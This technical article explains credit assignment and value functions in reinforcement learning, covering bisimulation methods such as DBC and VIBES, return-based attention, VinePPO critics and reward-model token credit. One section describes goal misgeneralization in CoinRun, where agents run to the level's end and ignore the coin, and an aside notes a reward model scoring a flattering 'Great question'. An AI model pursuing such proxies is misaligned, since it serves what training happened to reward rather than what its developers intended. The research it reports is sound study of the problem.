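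The bonus also ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score. Suppose a step scores 0.8, and two tokens have influences of +0.3 and −0.3 while the rest have none. With the researchers' settings, both tokens receive 1.0. A version that took the sign into account performed worse, and Wu and colleagues did not establish why.

Two other methods from 2026 keep the usual reward for the whole answer and change only how strongly it affects the update for each token. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues) gives more weight to tokens where the planned policy change points in a direction that would raise the reward model's score. This beat GRPO in all four settings tested. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* gives more credit to tokens that attention in the model's middle layers links most strongly to the final answer, and applies this to mathematics.

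*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 works on credit assignment, classes credit taken from a reward model as a proxy until someone checks it against an intervention. To check it, researchers return to the text just before a token, substitute another token, let the policy finish the answer many times, and compare the outcomes. Something other than the reward model must judge the outcomes, such as a test of correctness or a careful human reader. Deleting "Great question" from the example would lower the reward model's score, but the answer would still be 102.

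## Value functions in scenes full of distractions

In many games and simulated robot tasks, a formula supplies the reward, so there is no reward model to correct. The policy still needs a learned value function to estimate total future reward from camera images, and most of each image is irrelevant to the task. Filtering is harder here than in a reward model because a feature that doesn't affect the reward now may affect it later. An amber traffic light has no immediate effect on a driver's reward, but it changes what happens in the next few seconds. Bisimulation precisely defines which differences a value function can safely ignore.

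### Which situations can be merged

Two situations can go in the same group if every action gives the same reward in both and the same chance of reaching each group next. Suppose a robot faces a door that is open or closed, next to a poster whose colour is randomly red or blue at each step. An open door gives a reward of 1 and then closes, while a closed door gives no reward and takes one step to open.

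Grouping the four situations by the door satisfies the definition. Both situations with an open door pay 1 and lead to a closed door with certainty, because the chances of a red and a blue poster add up to one. Both situations with a closed door pay nothing and lead to an open door. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the values are

V(open) = 1 + 0.9 · V(closed) and V(closed) = 0.9 · V(open),

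which gives V(open) = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and V(closed) = 4.74, whatever the poster's colour. Grouping by the poster fails at once, since a red poster accompanies a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other.

Situations with equal rewards do not always belong in the same group. If the closed door took two steps to open and neither step gave a reward, the situations one step and two steps from opening would still need separate groups, because only the first leads directly to the open door. Their values would be 3.32 and 2.99, respectively.

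A bisimulation can still keep the poster, because leaving all four original situations separate also satisfies the definition. The coarsest bisimulation is the useful one, but even it keeps everything that affects future reward, whether or not that information can guide a choice. This robot has no choices to make, yet its value function must still depend on the door.

### Learned distances and their failures

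Exact grouping is too strict for camera images, because a tiny difference in reward keeps two situations apart. Researchers therefore often use a distance instead. For a given policy, it is

d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · W,

where r₁ and r₂ are the expected rewards, γ is the discount factor, and W is the average distance between the next situations when they are paired up as closely as possible. Two open doors with different posters are at distance 0. An open and a closed door swap places at each step, so their distance satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, which makes it 10. The distance is never smaller than the difference in value, but here it is far larger, since the values differ by only 0.53. The two doors pay out in alternation, and the distance adds up every gap in reward without letting later gaps offset earlier ones.

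Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, so that distances between the lists would match this distance. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), minimizes

(‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γW)²

over pairs of images, where z₁ and z₂ are the encodings and W compares the next encodings that a learned model predicts. With natural videos playing behind simulated robots, DBC was more robust than methods that learn to reconstruct the image. In a driving simulator it learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day.

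The loss has a trivial solution when rewards are rare. If the robot has not earned any reward, every reward gap is zero, and an encoder that maps all images to the same point fits perfectly, because 0 = 0 + 0.9 × 0. A value function built on that encoder gives an open door and a closed one the same value. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, identified this collapse and an opposite fault, in which the encodings grow without limit. They capped the size of the encodings and gave the policy a bonus for reaching situations that the model predicted badly. They also trained the encoder to keep enough information to identify the action that led from one situation to the next. The modified method handled rare rewards better and solved tasks with distractors on which earlier methods had failed.

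Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, found another error in DBC, which draws an action independently for each of the two situations it compares. Suppose steering left gives a reward of 1, steering right gives 0, and the policy picks each half the time. Comparing a situation with itself then gives an average reward gap of 0.5, although its distance from itself should be zero, and no encoder can meet that target. Bertran and colleagues used the same random numbers for both draws. This removed the error and improved results, even when combined with randomly altered training images.

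### What VIBES keeps

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) returned to groupings instead of distances. Its method, VIBES, is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict how situations unfold and trains its policy on the sequences it predicts. Dreamer, a leading family of such methods, compresses the camera images so far into a latent state, a list of numbers from which it must reconstruct the current image. Freed and colleagues point out that a self-driving car trained this way gets as much credit for reproducing the leaves on a tree as for reproducing a traffic light.

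VIBES drops the reconstruction. Its encoder reads the history of images and actions and produces a latent state sₜ at each step. Training maximizes the average of

Σₜ { log [p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / q(sₜ | history)] + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) }.

The first logarithm compares two predictions of the next latent state. The dynamics model p uses only the previous latent state and action, while the adversary q also uses the full image history. If the encoder omits information that would help predict the next latent state, the adversary can still get it from the images and will predict better, which lowers the objective. The second logarithm is high when the latent state and action predict the reward rₜ well.

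In the example of the door that takes two steps to open, suppose the latent state records only whether the door is open. When the door is closed, the dynamics model can assign a probability of at most 0.5 to it opening next. The adversary can count the steps in the history, so it predicts correctly every time. The first logarithm is then log(0.5/1) = −0.69, and the encoder can remove this loss by recording how long the door has been closed.

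The random poster has no effect on the objective. If the latent state omits the colour, neither network has to predict it. If the latent state includes the colour, both networks give it a probability of one half, and log(0.5/0.5) is zero. Without the adversary, recording the colour would add a penalty of 0.69 at every step. Recording a door that opened at random would add the same penalty, even though the door determines the reward. The adversary cancels the penalty for randomness that can't be predicted from history.

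The objective does not penalize encoding the poster, so something else has to exclude it. Freed and colleagues use a bottleneck. The latent state has 50 numbers. The encoder scales the vector of their means to length 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each number. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, this lets through at most about 190 bits per step, compared with about 169,000 bits in an uncompressed colour image of 84 × 84 pixels. A detailed video background will not fit, but a poster with two possible colours needs only one bit, so the limit alone would not exclude it.

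### What the theorems guarantee

Freed and colleagues prove that, under two ideal conditions, every encoder that maximizes the objective groups histories in a bisimulation. First, some encoder and model must be able to predict rewards and next latent states as well as the full history allows. Second, the training data must cover every history and action. Their own encoder cannot meet the first condition because its noise gives every latent value at least a tiny probability after every history, so no value identifies the state of the door with certainty.

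Another theorem, which does apply to this encoder, states that the objective equals C − Δ − M, where C is a constant and M measures the errors of the two predictive models. Δ is the information about rewards and next latent states that the history contains but the latent state lacks. Maximizing the objective therefore limits the loss of useful information, as far as the networks allow. However, nobody can measure Δ directly, and Freed and colleagues do not use it to derive how much reward a policy might lose.

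The theorems also assume a perfect adversary. In practice, the adversary takes one training step per model step, at a higher learning rate than the encoder. In a simulated running task, the adversary predicted better than the dynamics model throughout training, although the gap shrank about fifteenfold.

Neither theorem implies that VIBES discards distractors. An encoder that preserved the entire history would also lose no useful information, and its bisimulation could be the one that keeps every situation separate. The theory does not cover the bottleneck, so only experiments can show whether it works.

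### Videos, indoor scenes and a 100-link swimmer

The Distracting Control Suite plays natural videos behind simulated robots while the robots change colour and the camera moves. Freed and colleagues used its easy setting, with four videos for training and four others for testing. The table gives the average return after 500,000 steps, out of a maximum of 1,000. HRSSM combines a bisimulation distance with masking parts of the image, and CoRe learns to match its predictions to later encodings.

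| Method | Average of six tasks | Ball in cup | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 593 | 925 | 556 |
| VIBES networks with image reconstruction | 417 | 144 | 360 | 639 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe (published results) | 586 | 798 | 340 | 744 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 332 | 547 |
| DBC | 68 | 99 | 89 | 29 |

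VIBES had the best average, and the comparison with image reconstruction suggests that much of its advantage comes from the objective. Reacher accounts for more than half of VIBES's lead over HRSSM and is the only task where that lead is statistically significant by itself. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on what the robot's actions can change, but the reward in Reacher depends on a randomly placed target that the arm cannot move. On Walker, however, reconstruction did slightly better than VIBES, and CoRe did significantly better.

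The adversary made a large difference on Ball in cup but almost none on Reacher. Freed and colleagues expect it to matter least when the robot's surroundings follow fixed rules and the images show everything relevant. Since the simulator follows fixed rules, they attribute the benefit to moments when the background or the moving camera obscures the robot.

In Realistic ManiSkill, a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of one of 88 photographed indoor scenes. For each task, the last column gives the share of a latent state's nearest neighbours that come from the same scene. An encoder unaffected by the background would score about 1 per cent.

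| Method | Learned parameters | Lift cube | Turn tap | Neighbours from the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 | 8.0%, 5.6% |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 | not reported |
| DreamerV3, larger version | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 | 40.9%, 41.0% |
| DreamerV3, smaller version | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 | not reported |

VIBES had removed most, but not all, of the information about the scene. The larger DreamerV3 still had a higher average return on both tasks, even though its latent state was organized largely by background. A network with enough capacity can evidently encode the background and still control the arm. With six runs each, the differences in return were not statistically significant, but this does not establish that the methods are equally good. DreamerV3 also had about twice as much experience of the task, while VIBES used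 less than a third as many parameters. Training and testing used the same 88 scenes, so the experiment does not measure performance in unfamiliar rooms.

The third test used no images. A simulated snake with 100 links had to swim to a target, and its policy received 401 numbers: 99 joint angles, 300 body velocities and the two coordinates of the target relative to its nose. The policy chose four parameters of a wave that set the force at every joint. Over four runs, VIBES learned faster and reached higher returns than DreamerV3 and the version with reconstruction. This shows that the method doesn't depend on tricks for images, such as random cropping. The test is weaker evidence about distractors, because all 401 numbers describe the snake or its target, and the difficulty is reconstructing so many of them.

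Freed and colleagues also compared neighbouring latent states on Reacher and found that they had different backgrounds but similar positions of the arm relative to the target. Some showed the same arrangement rotated about the centre. Such a rotation changes every joint's absolute position but not the best actions, so VIBES had merged situations that call for the same behaviour.

A latent state built around one reward may be useless for another. If the robot's next job were to sort posters by colour, VIBES would have to relearn its representation.

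### Attention from differences in return

*Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) uses the return to decide where a robot should look. It multiplies the features of a camera image by a single smooth spot of attention, described by five numbers: two for position, two for width and height, and one for tilt. The robot learns this attention from its own successes and failures rather than from the recorded gaze of a human teacher.

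The method stores past views with the returns of their episodes. For each of 1,024 views, it finds the 16 most similar ones and picks one with a higher return and one with a lower return. The loss for the three is

max(0, D(z, z₊) − D(z, z₋) + α),

where D is the distance between two views after attention, z₊ has the higher return, z₋ has the lower, and α is a margin. Suppose three views look almost identical, but the gripper is aligned with a peg in the first two and slightly off in the third, whose episode earned less. Moving the spot to the gripper makes the third view stand out, and the loss falls.

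On simulated manipulation tasks with the PPO algorithm, the full method needed 2.52 times fewer steps than a network without attention to reach 50 per cent success on PokeCube. The comparison of returns added little on easy tasks. On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, attention alone failed once the scene contained clutter, and did worse than no attention. Attention trained with the comparison learned the task. These results are averages of only three runs.

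On the uncluttered PushT task, the comparison cut the number of steps processed per second by about a third, but the robot still reached 50 per cent success in 20 per cent less time than the baseline. When Lee and colleagues applied the comparison only every second or fourth update, training took about 15 per cent longer than the baseline.

VIBES learns from the reward at each step and from what follows, whereas this method credits a view with the return of a whole episode. A low return may therefore reflect a later mistake unrelated to the view. The method also needs returns that vary, because if almost every episode has a return of zero, the comparisons contain no information, much as DBC's distances collapse. A single spot cannot cover two objects that are far apart or separate a relevant object from a distractor directly behind it.

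### A poster that always matches the door

The poster in the example changed at random. Suppose instead that during training it was red whenever the door was open and blue whenever the door was closed. Only two situations occur, so grouping by the poster is the same as grouping by the door. A value function that ignores the door and assigns 5.26 to red and 4.74 to blue has no error in these situations. If someone later hangs a blue poster beside an open door, the function will undervalue that situation.

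Nothing in VIBES would filter out this poster, because the poster predicts the reward perfectly. The ideal theorem doesn't apply here, since it assumes training data that cover every history, including those with a blue poster beside an open door. The Distracting Control Suite doesn't test for this problem, because its videos play independently of the reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the same ambiguity in the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, because the reward was correct and the agent kept its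 abilities, but it pursued something that had only accompanied the reward.

The agent's success rate can hide its failure to seek the coin. In a later experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent mostly ran into coins on its route without seeking them out, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

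Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the value function that PPO trains alongside the policy. They compared its output for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps like those used on the robot rewards highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

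The policy had learned something different again, which was simply to move right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of it, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. Correcting the value function might therefore not have corrected the behaviour, even though the policy learns from the critic's estimates.

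A proxy can also be useful in training because it really does affect reward. In another of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for each chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so each extra key let the agent open one more chest. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A filter should keep the keys, since they affect future reward in both kinds of level. The agent had learned the wrong relation between keys and reward, much like the feeding robot that used the spoon's position in the wrong form.

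In the original CoinRun levels, the wall and the coin predict the reward equally well, so a method that learns only from images and rewards has no evidence for preferring the coin. Training on levels that separate the two helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

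### Value functions for reasoning steps

Training a language model with PPO also involves a critic, which estimates after each part of an answer how likely the answer is to succeed. The policy learns which steps helped from changes in this estimate. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested these estimates on partial solutions to competition mathematics problems, sampling five possible next steps for each. To find the true value of a step, they had the model finish the solution from there 256 times and counted the correct answers. For most of training, the critic picked the best of the five steps about as often as random guessing would, and it improved only slightly later.

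The same critics looked well trained by the usual measure, since they explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in outcomes. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the model solves one problem 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time. A critic that recognizes the problem and outputs 0.95 or 0.05 at every step explains 81 per cent of the variance in success, but it has learned only how difficult each problem is and gives no information about which next step is better.

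Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so the best of five steps may be only slightly better than the others. These small differences cannot explain the whole failure, because a simpler estimate identified the best step with high accuracy on the same test. Their method, VinePPO, discards the critic. At each intermediate step, it has the model complete the solution nine times and uses the share of correct answers as the value. If three of nine completions succeed before a step and eight of nine after it, the step's advantage is 5/9, or 0.56.

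The extra completions made each training step up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. It also reached higher final accuracy than PPO and than methods such as GRPO, which give every token in an answer the same credit. VinePPO and PPO used the same settings apart from the value estimates, so the comparison is good evidence that the critic limited PPO's performance. The result is from 2024, and the models are small by current standards. Larger critics may rank steps better.

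Later research has mostly looked for other ways to assign credit. Zhang surveyed work up to July 2026 and counted 56 methods whose main purpose is credit assignment. Of these, 21 concern reasoning and 31 wholly or partly concern agents that browse the web, use tools or write software over many turns. VinePPO's approach is harder to apply to agents because it depends on returning to an earlier point and trying again. A program can feed a partial solution back into a language model, but it often cannot restore a website or another company's server to its earlier state.

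Even with text alone, returning to an earlier point is not always exact, because feeding the words back in does not restore the model's cached calculations or the state of its random sampling. The survey cites evidence that this adds noise to the credit assigned to individual tokens. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure that noise before interpreting small differences between steps.

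If an agent can't return to an earlier state, its log may not show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose the agent refreshes a web page whenever a hidden server is slow, and every run succeeds. The slow runs may have succeeded because of the refresh. Or they may have succeeded anyway, and refreshing would have made the fast runs fail if the agent had tried it there. The log is the same in both cases, so a value function trained on it can't distinguish them.
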